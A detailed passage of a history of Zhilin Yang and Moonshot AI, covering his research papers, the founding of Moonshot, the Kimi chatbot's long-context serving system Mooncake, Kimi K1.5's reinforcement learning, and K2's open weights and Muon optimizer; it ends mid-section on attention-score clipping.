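A language model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, from which it computes the probability of every possible next token. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), by Yang, Dai and Yang's two advisers, Salakhutdinov and Cohen, showed that this can limit the model's accuracy. The correct log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. The paper proved that if d is smaller than the rank minus 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context. At the time d was usually a few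 hundred, while a vocabulary could have 100,000 tokens. The four researchers gave evidence that the table for real language has such a high rank, but could not prove it. Their remedy was to compute several sets of probabilities and take a weighted average, which lowered the best perplexity on the Penn Treebank test from 51.1 to 47.7. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) built on the theorem.

HotpotQA, a collection of 113,000 questions, has stayed in use longer than any of these models. Yang created it with Peng Qi of Stanford and Saizheng Zhang of the Mila institute in Montreal, again as equal first authors. To answer a question, a system has to combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article, for example by finding out who founded a company and then where that person was born (Yang, Qi and colleagues, *HotpotQA*, 2018). The collection also marks the sentences that support each answer, so researchers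 can check whether a system found the right evidence. In August 2026, *KGCaRe* still used 500 of the questions to test a new method.

### Was long context his theme from the start?

Transformer-XL shows that Yang was working on long context four years before he founded Moonshot, whose first chatbot became known for handling long documents. But he came to the subject late in his doctorate, and descriptions of his research from those years put another topic first.

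NVIDIA's *Zhilin Yang*, a profile from his third year as a doctoral student, says he aimed to teach AI to learn language as people do, especially "without a large, static labeled dataset". Such datasets contain examples that people have marked with the right answer, and Yang wanted models to learn more from plain text. Siebel Scholars' *Zhilin Yang*, from a fellowship programme, describes his focus as "versatile deep representations" for understanding language. It counts 12 papers in two years, nine with Yang as first author, and singles out the one on the softmax bottleneck, but like the NVIDIA profile it does not mention long texts.

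Yang aimed to learn more from unlabelled text throughout his doctorate, while long context was the central subject of only one of his best-known papers from those years, Transformer-XL. The title of his 2019 thesis, *Advances in Generative Feature Learning*, fits that aim. (The bibliography page *Zhilin Yang* dates the doctorate to 2020, but Carnegie Mellon dates it to 2019.) The softmax paper is about how strongly the next word depends on its context, but that context can be short. HotpotQA requires a system to combine several texts, which is closer to his later theme of long context. XLNet reuses the stored segments from Transformer-XL, but Yang and Dai trained it on sequences of only 512 tokens, and its main purpose was to learn more from unlabelled text.

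## From Recurrent AI to the founding of Moonshot in March 2023

While Yang was working on Transformer-XL and XLNet, he was also helping to run Recurrent AI, which he had started in 2016, a year into his doctorate, with Zhang Yutao and Chen Qicong. The company's Chinese name, 循环智能, begins with the word Chinese researchers use for recurrent networks. Chen had also studied at Carnegie Mellon, according to Caixin Global. Zhang Yutao, the chief technology officer, was a doctoral student at Tsinghua until 2018, according to The Org's *Yutao Zhang*, so at least two of the three founders were students when the company began.

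### Software for sales calls

Recurrent AI sold software that analysed conversations between salespeople and customers. According to *Recurrent AI*, a page by GSR Ventures, one of the company's investors, the software transcribed recorded calls, checked their quality automatically, built a profile of each customer and produced reports. The business site EqualOcean explains that it did this by picking out keywords and labelling parts of the conversation, which gave the client data it could search and count. For example, if parents kept asking about refunds on a tutoring company's sales calls, a manager could find those calls and compare how the most successful salespeople had answered.

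Speech recognition was one of the few practical uses of language models at the time. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound alike, and a language model helps a program choose the more probable wording. Yang laughed about this modest role in an interview with the journalist Zhang Xiaojun for Tencent News in February 2024. He had decided in 2017 to concentrate on language models because he thought they were a very important problem, and he later came to see them as the only important one. (The interview is available in English in Zhang Xiaojun (2024), in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*.) Recurrent AI also used Transformer-XL, whose longer context is useful when a customer refers back to something from the start of a call.

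The company's first clients were in finance, education and internet services, where companies talk to large numbers of customers. In 2020 it raised $12 million in a round led by Sequoia China (now HongShan, or HSG). Caixin Global reports that it raised nearly $100 million in total and also names ZhenFund, GSR Ventures and Boyu Capital as investors.

### PanGu and Wu Dao

Yang also took part in two of the first attempts to build very large Chinese language models. One was PanGu NLP, which Recurrent AI worked on with Huawei's cloud-computing division. It appeared in 2021 and was promoted as the industry's first Chinese-language model with 100 billion parameters. The other was Wu Dao, a project of the government-supported Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The largest Wu Dao model, from June 2021, was a mixture of experts with 1.75 trillion parameters.

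Accounts differ on Yang's role in Wu Dao and PanGu. Caixin Global writes that he "participated" in Wu Dao and credits the PanGu work to Recurrent AI as a company. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* (2025) calls him a "technical contributor" to both. Other accounts say he led a team on Wu Dao.

Research papers are better evidence of Yang's work on Wu Dao. In March 2021, he and five co-authors published FastMoE, a free program for training mixture-of-experts models on ordinary graphics chips, which the Wu Dao team used for its largest model. The same month, he and six co-authors published GLM, a training method from the same project. GLM hides stretches of a text and trains the model to write them back token by token. The model fills in the stretches in shuffled order, much as XLNet does with single words.

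Tang Jie, who taught Yang at Tsinghua, is the last author of both papers, the position usually given to the head of a laboratory. Yang is fourth author of one and sixth of the other, so "technical contributor" seems about right, though he could still have led a smaller group within the project. Tang's company, Z.ai, later named its models after GLM, so K3's rival GLM-5.2 takes its name from a paper Yang co-wrote.

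### How ChatGPT changed his plans

Yang told Zhang Xiaojun that he was already recruiting a team and trying out ideas when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the release sped up an existing plan. According to *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off* (Sun, 2024), Zhu Xiaohu, a partner at GSR, says Moonshot had been a project inside Recurrent AI for more than two years. GSR is one of five investors that took Yang and Zhang Yutao to arbitration over the split, so Zhu has an interest in dating Moonshot early and Yang in dating it late.

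According to Caixin Global, Yang saw late 2022 as a turning point because the internet held enough good text to train on, the computing infrastructure had matured, and researchers had learned to train transformers effectively. In the interview with Zhang Xiaojun, he talked instead about money and people. Training a general model takes a lot of both, and until then most Chinese AI specialists had worked on narrower products. He expected that, because of ChatGPT, investors would fund such a model and researchers would leave their jobs to work on it.

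Yang spent a month or two in the United States around the turn of the year, looking for people to talk to. In Silicon Valley he found employees using ChatGPT to write their performance reviews, and friends awake at two in the morning, excited and afraid of missing out. One night he worked out what his own company would need, starting with the amount of computation and then factoring in the costs of training and running the model and the likely number of users. He concluded he had to raise at least $100 million within a few months. He told few people, because he thought nobody would believe it was possible.

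Yang gave no details of the sum, but a rough version shows why it was so large. He put the best models of early 2024 at between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations of training. Suppose a chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent:

- 10²⁵ operations take 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds of chip time, or about 7 million hours, and cost about $14 million.
- 10²⁶ operations take ten times as long and cost about $140 million.

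Salaries, failed experiments and the cost of serving users come on top.

Yang started raising money in February 2023, while still in America, and most of it came from Chinese investors. He later said the chance had lasted only a month, because investors had not yet reacted to ChatGPT in December or January, and April would have been too late. His claim about April is doubtful, since Baichuan and StepFun, two more of the "six tigers", both started that month and also found backers.

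### Why a new company

Yang started a new company instead of trying to build a large model inside Recurrent AI or at a large technology company. He told Zhang Xiaojun that it is very hard to create a new organisation within an old culture, and gave the example of Google, where he had interned. By his account, Google's researchers had the right ideas, but five people would pursue one version and five another, with nobody directing them towards a common goal. He said a laboratory like that could invent the transformer but could not produce ChatGPT, which also took large-scale engineering and a product with users.

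In the interview, he discussed businesses similar to Recurrent AI's, though not Recurrent AI's own prospects. He said many companies had built customer-service and dialogue systems, some fairly large, before general models overtook their technology. He warned that anyone who built only applications might be "crushed in a year". Recurrent AI sold to businesses, but Moonshot decided from its first day to make a consumer product.

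Yang and Zhang Yutao left Recurrent AI early in 2023, and Recurrent AI received a stake in Moonshot. Chen Qicong is not on any of the lists of Moonshot's founders.

### Who the co-founders are

The Wire China names Zhou Xinyu, Wu Yuxin and Zhang Yutao as Yang's co-founders. Caixin Global leaves out Wu, and The Next Web (2026) leaves out Zhang Yutao.

The longer list is probably right. The evidence for including Zhang Yutao is strong: TechNode's *Moonshot AI $3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024) and Sun both call him co-founder and chief technology officer, and the investors named him alongside Yang in the arbitration. Some lists may omit him because of his education. LabIndex's *Moonshot AI*, a company profile, credits the founding to "three Tsinghua classmates", which would fit Yang, Zhou and Wu, while Zhang Yutao took his first degree in Nanjing and came to Tsinghua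 in 2013 as a doctoral student.

Zhou and Wu had both worked on computer vision. In 2016 they and four others published DoReFa-Net, a method from the Chinese company Megvii that lets image-recognition networks work with numbers only a few bits long. Kimi K3's four-bit weights save memory on the same principle. Wu later joined Facebook's AI laboratory, where he and Kaiming He published group normalization in 2018, a widely used technique that keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range during training.

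At Moonshot, Zhou is in charge of model training and Zhang Yutao is chief technology officer, according to Caixin Global. Wu's duties are less clear. All four founders were still with the company in September 2025, when The Wire China profiled it.

Only Zhou is known to have played with Yang in Splay, and The Wire China mentions the band only in connection with Zhou. Some accounts also call Wu a bandmate, perhaps because they combine two facts, that the founders knew each other from Tsinghua and that some of them played music. Aresu, in *Zhilin Yang, who is the Chinese drummer and creator of Kimi*, describes the founders in general as amateur musicians. He also says Yang both drummed and sang, which would reconcile Sing Tao Daily's "lead singer" with the profiles that call him the drummer.

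Yang said he first looked to hire "geniuses" with direct experience of training large models, and for a long time the company had only 30 to 40 people. He added product managers and other specialists later.

### The name

Zhang Xiaojun dates the founding of Moonshot to 1 March 2023, fifty years to the day after Pink Floyd released *The Dark Side of the Moon* in the United States. Aresu writes that the founders chose the name to mark the anniversary. Tech Buzz China gives an April date, which may refer to a later step such as the company's registration, but the anniversary makes March more likely.

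The English name refers to a very ambitious project, after the American moon landings. Yang uses "moonshot" for the planned, large-scale effort he felt was missing at Google. He has also given the Chinese name a meaning beyond the album. In an interview quoted by Tech Buzz China, he compares his company's goal to the moon, of which people usually see only the lit side while the dark side "remains mysterious".

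When Zhang Xiaojun visited Moonshot's office in early 2024, there was a white piano at the door with a Pink Floyd album on it, but no company logo. Yang said he did not know who had put the album there.

### Artificial general intelligence and the three milestones

Yang's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. He told Zhang Xiaojun it was the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. He rejected the label "China's OpenAI" because he expected AGI companies to compete worldwide. In another interview from February 2024, translated by ChinaTalk, he said he wanted to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He argued that a company that ignored commercial value would struggle to make a great product.

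Yang's confidence is based on scaling laws, the regular patterns in how a model's predictions improve as developers add parameters, data and computation. When Zhang Xiaojun asked how likely these laws were to eventually fail, Yang answered "About 0." He set three milestones on the way to AGI.

The first is long context. Yang compares the context window to computer memory, which has grown by several orders of magnitude since the first computers, and expects context windows to grow similarly. He also wants a model to keep a user's whole history in context, so that it adapts to that person without further training. He warns that a larger window is of little use unless the model can recall the details accurately and reason about them.

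The second is a single model of the world that handles text, images, video and anything else in the same way. A computer can store all of these as zeros and ones, and Yang wants a language model to be equally general, predicting the next piece of a video much as it predicts the next word.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had been Yang's co-author when Yang was a student, considered this a dead end. Text has a finite set of symbols, so a model can give each possible next one a probability. LeCun argued that a video can continue in so many ways that predicting its pixels is wasteful and the uncertainty unmanageable. Yang replied that a model has to capture how the world works to predict video well, but can leave the rest to chance. For example, it needs to get the shape of a glass right, but the glass could be green or red. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to put video and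 language into the same model. Kimi K2.5 only partly combines them, since it accepts images and video but answers in text.

The third milestone is a system that keeps improving without new data from people. Yang describes today's AI as a box with two cables, one for power and one for data. He wants to unplug the data cable and have the model write its own training material. He said this was fairly easy in mathematics and programming, but that there was no complete solution for other subjects. He predicted that by 2026 developers might use ten times as much computation to generate such data as to train on it. He has wanted to depend less on human labelling since his doctorate.

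In February 2024 Yang expected to reach the second and third milestones in two to three years (by early 2027 at the latest), "possibly faster". He also estimated that true AGI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than any Chinese start-up had raised from investors, and said the company would have to earn part of the money itself.

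## The Kimi chatbot and the bet on long context, 2023 to early 2025

Moonshot launched Kimi, named after Yang's English nickname, as a closed test in October 2023 and opened it to the public on 16 November. Kimi answered questions and drafted text like other chatbots, but it accepted up to 200,000 Chinese characters (about 128,000 tokens) in one conversation, enough for a novel.

In March 2024 Moonshot claimed that Kimi could handle 2 million characters, or about 1.3 million tokens at the same rate. Only invited testers could use this version at first, so most people couldn't check the claim. The news still drew so many users that Kimi went down for two days from 21 March, and Moonshot apologised. By May, users could pay for priority, from 5.2 yuan for four days to 399 yuan for a year.

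In November 2024 Yang said that Kimi had more than 36 million monthly users. An outside estimate for that year, iDigital's *2024年移动端AI应用场景研究报告* (2025), puts ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, at 46.87 million and Kimi only in the class of apps with ten million or more. The report covers only mobile apps, while Yang's figure may also include people who used Kimi's website, where long documents are easier to handle, so both could be right.

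### Context as memory

According to Caixin Global, Moonshot's early strategy treated long context as "a new form of computer memory", the comparison Yang used for his first milestone. A computer works directly on the data in its memory and has to fetch everything else from a disk. Likewise, a language model works directly on the text in its context window. If a document doesn't fit, a separate search program usually selects the passages that seem relevant and gives the model only those.

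If a lawyer asks whether anything in a 300-page contract contradicts clause 12, a search program may miss the contradicting clause because the wording is different. A model with the whole contract in its context window can at least compare the two clauses. Moonshot called Kimi's window "lossless", meaning the model took in the full text without shortening it first.

Unlike computer memory, a long window does not guarantee exact recall, as Yang himself warned. It is also expensive to fill.

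### The cost of a long text

To keep the details of Kimi's own model secret, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mooncake*, did their calculations with LLaMA3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Its key-value cache takes up this much memory for each token:

80 layers × 2 × (8,192 ÷ 8) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes

The first 2 stands for the key and the value. Each layer works with 8,192 numbers per token, but groups of eight queries share one key and one value, which makes the cache eight times smaller. Each number takes two bytes. The cache therefore grows as follows:

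- 8,000 tokens need 2.6 gigabytes.
- 128,000 tokens, Kimi's limit at launch, need 42 gigabytes.
- 1.28 million tokens, or about 2 million Chinese characters, need 420 gigabytes.

A server with eight of Nvidia's A800 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory. The model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The remaining 500 can hold the caches of 11 conversations of 128,000 tokens each, or of only one conversation of 2 million characters.

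Reading the text also takes computation. For a text of n tokens, Qin and colleagues estimate the number of operations as:

80 × (4 × n² × 8,192 + 22 × n × 8,192²)

The first term, with n squared, is the work of comparing tokens in attention, and the second is the work done in the rest of the model. Attention is the larger term beyond about 45,000 tokens. At the server's top theoretical speed, reading 8,000 tokens takes 0.45 seconds and reading 128,000 takes 23 seconds. The longer text has 16 times as many tokens but needs 52 times as much work. Real chips run below their top speed, so users wait longer.

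### Mooncake

Moonshot built Mooncake, the system that runs Kimi for its users, with researchers at Tsinghua. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) first described it in mid-2024. A chatbot reads the whole prompt at once, which requires a lot of computation, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which mostly requires memory. If one machine does both, reading one user's 100,000-token document can delay the answers it is writing for everyone else. Mooncake therefore assigns reading and writing to separate groups of machines.

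Both groups share a pool of key-value caches stored in the servers' ordinary memory and disks. This hardware costs far less than the memory on the AI chips and would otherwise be mostly idle. When a user asks a second question about the same document, Mooncake can load the document's cache from the pool instead of processing the document again.

This works only if the two prompts start with the same text, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. Mooncake cuts each prompt into blocks and labels each block using its own tokens and all the earlier ones, so blocks with matching labels have the same text up to that point. In one pair of real requests, the prompts had 6,955 and 6,472 tokens and shared their first 12 blocks of 512 tokens each. For the second request, Mooncake could reuse the keys and values for those 6,144 tokens and had to process only the remaining 328.

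A request goes through four steps:

1. A reading machine loads whatever part of the cache it can reuse.
2. It processes the rest of the prompt. If this is long, several machines work on different chunks at the same time.
3. It sends the cache to a writing machine layer by layer, while it is still working on later layers.
4. The writing machine adds the request to the batch of answers it is already producing.

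A scheduler called Conductor chooses the machines. For each reading machine, it adds up the expected time in the queue, the time to fetch the cache and the time to read what is left, then picks the machine with the lowest total. In a replay of real conversations, the average wait for the first token was 19.65 seconds with random selection, 5.27 seconds when the scheduler picked the least busy machine, and 3.07 seconds with Conductor's method.

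Kimi also had more users than its machines could serve, and chips were too scarce to add more at short notice. Mooncake therefore turns some requests away. It is best to reject them early, before reading the prompt, because reading is wasted work if no machine is free to write the answer. But the first version of this rule made the load swing. When the writing machines were full, Conductor refused new requests and the reading machines sat idle. Once the writing machines had caught up, Conductor let in too many requests at once. Predicting the near-term load reduced the swings. In a test with 23,000 requests at twice the normal rate, refusals fell from 4,183 to 3,771 with early rejection and to 3,589 with prediction.

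### How much Mooncake gained

In the 2024 paper's tests on replayed Kimi traffic, Mooncake handled about 75 per cent more requests within set time limits than vLLM, a widely used free program for running language models. The gain was 20 to 40 per cent on two public collections of long texts and up to 525 per cent on artificial requests of up to 128,000 tokens.

The gain depends heavily on how much delay is allowed between tokens. In the 2025 tests on real conversations, Mooncake's advantage over vLLM was 498 per cent with a limit of 0.1 seconds, but 59 per cent with a limit of 0.3 seconds. vLLM failed on most requests at the stricter limit, so any system that could meet it would look many times better.

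According to Moonshot's records of Kimi's daily operation, Mooncake more than doubled the number of requests the company could serve on the same chips. Compared with Moonshot's earlier system, which was based on vLLM, it served 115 per cent more requests on clusters of A800 chips and 107 per cent more on the newer H800s. By early 2025 Mooncake ran on thousands of machines and processed more than 100 billion tokens a day.

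The published traffic samples also give an idea of how people used the long window. In one hour of conversations, prompts averaged about 12,000 tokens, so most users needed less than a tenth of Kimi's original window. The longest prompt had 128,000 tokens, far short of 2 million characters. An average of 12,000 tokens is still long for a chatbot, and answers averaged only 343.

According to IETF slides, Mooncake handled the surge of March 2024, though Kimi was down for two days during it. Moonshot and its partners published Mooncake's code in November 2024, and Alibaba and Ant, a financial technology company, adopted it. The 2025 paper won best paper at FAST, a data storage conference, and Nvidia used parts of Mooncake in Dynamo, its own system for running models.

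### The advertising race

By 2024 many Chinese chatbots could do similar things, and their makers competed for users through advertising. TMTPost, a Chinese technology site, quoted one founder as saying, "This year, when we meet again, the biggest headache is user growth." In June 2024 China's generative AI apps together had 61.7 million monthly users, more than seven times as many as a year before.

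The companies do not publish their advertising spending, so the available figures are outside estimates. The analytics firm AppGrowing, cited by Jiang in the *South China Morning Post*, estimated that Chinese AI companies spent more than 500 million yuan ($70 million) in the third quarter of 2024. Zhangxinyue (2025) puts Kimi's spending in October alone at 199 million yuan, which made it the 16th-largest advertiser among all apps in China. The shopping app Pinduoduo ranked first with 1.159 billion yuan, almost six times as much.

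These two estimates are hard to reconcile, since Moonshot would have spent about 40 per cent as much on advertising Kimi in one month as the whole industry had spent in the previous three. Spending may have jumped in the autumn, or the estimates may cover different kinds of advertising. If the October figure is right, a year of advertising at that pace would have cost Moonshot about $335 million, around a quarter of the $1.3 billion or more it raised in 2024.

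### Kimi K1.5

On 20 January 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K1.5, a model that accepts text and images and writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in 2024 with o1. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) argued that the supply of good text for pre-training is limited, which is why Moonshot turned to reinforcement learning.

K1.5 also used long context for reasoning. The team trained it with a window of 128,000 tokens, and its results kept improving as it used more of the window to reason. Long solutions are slow to generate, and a single one can delay a whole round of training, so the team limited the number of tokens per round. The system saved unfinished solutions and continued them in the next round.

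Moonshot did not use tree search, which many researchers had expected reasoning models to need. This technique, used in the best Go programs, keeps many partial solutions, estimates how promising each one is and extends the best. Moonshot also did not use a value function, usually a second neural network, which produces those estimates. A model with a long context window can try one approach, identify a mistake and try another in a single text, so it does not need a separate program to manage the branches.

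The team objected that value functions can discourage useful mistakes. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, checks the second result, corrects it to 68 and arrives at 408. A value function would penalize the step with the 58. K1.5's training rewarded the whole solution when the final answer was right, so the model also learned to check its work and recover from errors.

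For each problem, the model wrote several solutions, and the training program compared each one's reward with their average. If three of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.375. The correct ones are 0.625 above it and become more likely, while the incorrect ones are 0.375 below it and become less likely. Another term limited how much the model changed in one step.

Rewarding only the answer led the model to write longer and longer solutions, so the team added a reward for brevity:

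0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

If the solutions to a problem range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a correct solution of 4,000 tokens gets a length reward of 0.25 and a correct one of 10,000 gets −0.5. A wrong solution can lose points for length but never gains any for being short. The team introduced the length reward gradually because it slowed learning at the start.

Moonshot also transferred some of the ability to a version that gives short answers. Its methods included averaging the weights of the long-reasoning model with those of an ordinary one, and generating eight solutions and training on the shortest correct one. The short version scored 60.8 on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Moonshot advertised leads of up to 550 per cent over models such as GPT-4o, but that figure comes from this one test, where GPT-4o scored 9.3.

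The table gives the full version's results against o1, as Moonshot reported them.

| Test | Kimi K1.5 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.5 | 74.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile) | 94 | 94 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.5 | 67.2 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 74.9 | 71.0 |
| MMMU (university subjects with images) | 70.0 | 77.3 |

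Moonshot's claim that K1.5 matched o1 was fair for mathematics, though K1.5's lead on AIME was only about one question out of 30. K1.5 was clearly behind o1 on LiveCodeBench and MMMU. Newer models have long since overtaken both K1.5 and o1.

### Why R1 got the attention

DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on the same day. Specialists noticed both models, and *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, discussed them together as models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 and 97.3 on the two mathematics tests, slightly higher than K1.5, but R1 could not process images. The difference in ability was too small to explain why R1 became world news and K1.5 did not.

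The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek published R1's weights and Moonshot kept K1.5's private. Researchers and companies could run R1 themselves, but they had only Moonshot's paper on K1.5, which appeared two days after the model. Coverage of R1's low cost and what it meant for American chip companies also reached people with no interest in how models learn to reason.

### The change of strategy

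Kimi ranked third among Chinese AI apps by monthly users in August 2024 and seventh in June 2025, according to figures from the tracking site aicpb.com cited in Reuters' *China's Moonshot AI releases open-source model to reclaim market position* (2025). The rankings are ten months apart, so they do not show how far Kimi fell in the weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Reuters links the decline to DeepSeek's low-cost models, but other rivals contributed. In February 2025 Tencent began promoting its chatbot Yuanbao across nearly all its products, and Yuanbao overtook Doubao and Kimi in downloads, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Boosts Paid Ads for AI Assistant App*.

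That same month, Moonshot stopped advertising in several Android app stores and other Android channels and ended its work with outside advertising platforms, according to Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek’s Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget*, which cites the Chinese outlet Jiemian. Staff heard that the reasons were "external factors and internal strategic changes".

zhangxinyue offers a more flattering reason, that Kimi was attracting enough users without advertisements. Kimi's falling rank makes this doubtful. All the other "six tigers" except StepFun had also reduced or paused their advertising, which suggests a cause they had in common. Caixin Global's explanation fits better. After R1, investors cared less about how many users a company had and more about how good its model was, so there was less reason to pay for users.

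Caixin Global also reports that Moonshot abandoned its "K1 model" to focus on the more ambitious K2. This probably means the line of models that included K1.5, then only weeks or months old. Moonshot could still use the methods from that line, since reinforcement learning can improve any capable model, and a stronger model has more abilities to build on.

Moonshot attracted little attention while it worked on K2. In July 2025, when Moonshot released K2 with open weights, Lingua Sinica wrote that some observers had assumed in May that the company was out of action.

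## Kimi K2 and the turn to open weights, 2025 to mid-2026

Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025 and published its weights, after keeping those of K1.5 private. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), describes two versions. K2-Base, which had only been pre-trained, was for researchers and developers who wanted to train it further. K2-Instruct, the post-trained version, was for chat and agents.

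Moonshot had already published a smaller model, Moonlight, in February 2025. The company built the 16-billion-parameter model to test Muon, the training method it later used for K2.

### Why Moonshot published the weights

In a Chinese blog post, a developer who worked on K2 gave three reasons for releasing its weights. Kellogg (2025) quotes the post in a ChatGPT translation in *Bluesky Thread*. The first reason was "to gain reputation", because the developer thought K2 would have attracted far less attention as a closed service. The second was outside help. Within 24 hours, volunteers had produced a version for Apple computers and a compressed four-bit version, work that Moonshot did not have the staff to do.

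The third reason was that publishing the weights forces a company to build a better model. A closed chatbot can hide dozens of models and hand-built workflows behind one interface, so users can't tell how much of a good answer comes from the model itself. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the model. The developer thought a start-up that relied on such workflows would become mediocre and lose to large companies, which have enough product managers to refine every detail of the interface.

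Outsiders put more weight on Moonshot's position in the market. A Reuters story, which InnovationAus ran as *China’s Moonshot AI releases new open-source model*, described K2 as an attempt to win back lost ground in China. Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, in the *South China Morning Post*, described the release as part of a wider trend among AI developers, who hoped that open models would spread further. A year later, *Scientific American*'s *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* noted another advantage of open models, which is that companies run them on their own computing power. This matters to Moonshot, which has repeatedly had more users than its chips could serve.

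These explanations are compatible, and the developer's first reason is close to Reuters' interpretation. Moonshot had also just seen DeepSeek's open-weight R1 become world news while its own K1.5 went largely unnoticed.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

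### How Muon changes the weights

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes how fast the model's error on a batch of text would rise or fall as each weight changed. An optimizer uses these rates, called gradients, to update the weights. Most developers of large models used an optimizer called AdamW. Keller Jordan and others introduced another optimizer, Muon, in 2024 and tested it on small models. Liu, Su and colleagues adapted it for large models at Moonshot and described the work in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025).

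AdamW handles each weight separately. It keeps running averages of the weight's gradient and the gradient's square, then uses the second to scale the first so that all weights move by similar amounts. Muon instead works on a whole matrix of weights, a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another.

Suppose the averaged gradient of a tiny matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It turns the vector (1, 1) into (4, 4), which is four times as long, and (1, −1) into (2, −2), which is twice as long.

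- If the gradient stays the same from step to step, AdamW divides each entry by its own size and gets the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). This update turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), so the model learns nothing about inputs of that kind.
- Muon gets the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). This update leaves both lists at their original length, so the model learns equally about both.

In general, a matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are essentially rotations and Σ contains the amounts of stretching, here 4 and 2. Muon sets all of these amounts to about 1, which leaves UVᵀ. Each step then works as follows:

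1. Add the new gradient to 0.95 times the old running total M.
2. Compute O, an approximation of UVᵀ.
3. Change the weights W to W − η × (0.2 × √n × O + λ × W).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, n is the longer side of the matrix, and λ controls how much the weights shrink at each step.

Computing UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with repeated matrix multiplications. It first scales M down, which turns 4 and 2 into about 0.89 and 0.45. Each round replaces every stretch x with 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. After one round, the two values are closer together, at 0.83 and 1.15. Liu, Su and colleagues used five rounds. Ten rounds approximated UVᵀ more accurately but didn't produce a better model.

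The factor √n and the term λ × W were Moonshot's two main changes to Muon for large models. Without √n, the size of Muon's updates depends on the shape of the matrix. In a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, a typical entry of O is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, and multiplying by 0.2 × √4,096 brings it to 0.2. This is about the size of AdamW's updates, so developers can reuse the learning rate they found for AdamW.

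The second change, weight decay, keeps the weights from growing too large for the chips' number format. In a test on models with 800 million parameters, the model trained using Muon without weight decay learned faster at first but later fell behind the one trained with it.

Muon keeps only one running total per weight, so it takes half as much extra memory as AdamW. But it needs the full matrix in one place, so chips that each hold a piece have to exchange up to 25 per cent more data.

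### Does Muon halve the cost of training?

Liu, Su and colleagues trained models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters with two optimizers, Muon and AdamW. From the trend, they calculated that Muon needed about 52 per cent as much computation as AdamW to reach the same error. The claim that Muon is twice as efficient comes from this calculation.

They then trained two versions of Moonlight on 1.2 trillion tokens each, one with Muon and one with AdamW. The Muon version was clearly better at programming (37.2 against 29.3 on the HumanEval test) and competition mathematics (19.8 against 16.1). The two were almost equal on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (60.4 and 60.2), and the AdamW version was ahead on BBH, a set of reasoning problems.

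Other researchers have since tested Muon, with mixed results. *Muon* (2025) supported the doubling in efficiency, finding that Muon needed 48 to 52 per cent as much computation as AdamW. The same month, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted a formula to its own tests on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, and predicted that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion. But with the usual 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the predicted difference in error is only about 0.002, which is smaller than the formula's typical inaccuracy of 0.003 to 0.005.

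Larger tests have not confirmed that prediction. In July 2026, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reported that Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW in models of 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. Unlike AdamW, Muon also continued to improve with larger batches. This is useful to Moonshot because it trained K2 with batches of 67 million tokens.

The best recent estimate of the saving is lower than Moonshot's. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much computation as Muon to reach the same error. By that estimate, Muon would cut computation by about a third rather than a half, which is still a large saving on a model the size of K2.

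### QK-clip: keeping attention scores in check

When Moonshot tried Muon on larger models, attention scores grew too large. After softmax, a token that leads another by 10 points gets about 22,000 times as much attention, so when scores are in the hundreds, one token usually gets almost all of it. A small change to the weights can then switch attention to a different token, and the model's error may jump. A severe jump, or loss spike, can ruin a training run.

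In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), this happened more often with Muon than with AdamW. Existing remedies did not suit K2. One caps the scores after the model computes them, but the queries and keys that produce them can keep growing. Another rescales the queries and keys, but it needs the full keys, which K2 stores only in compressed form.

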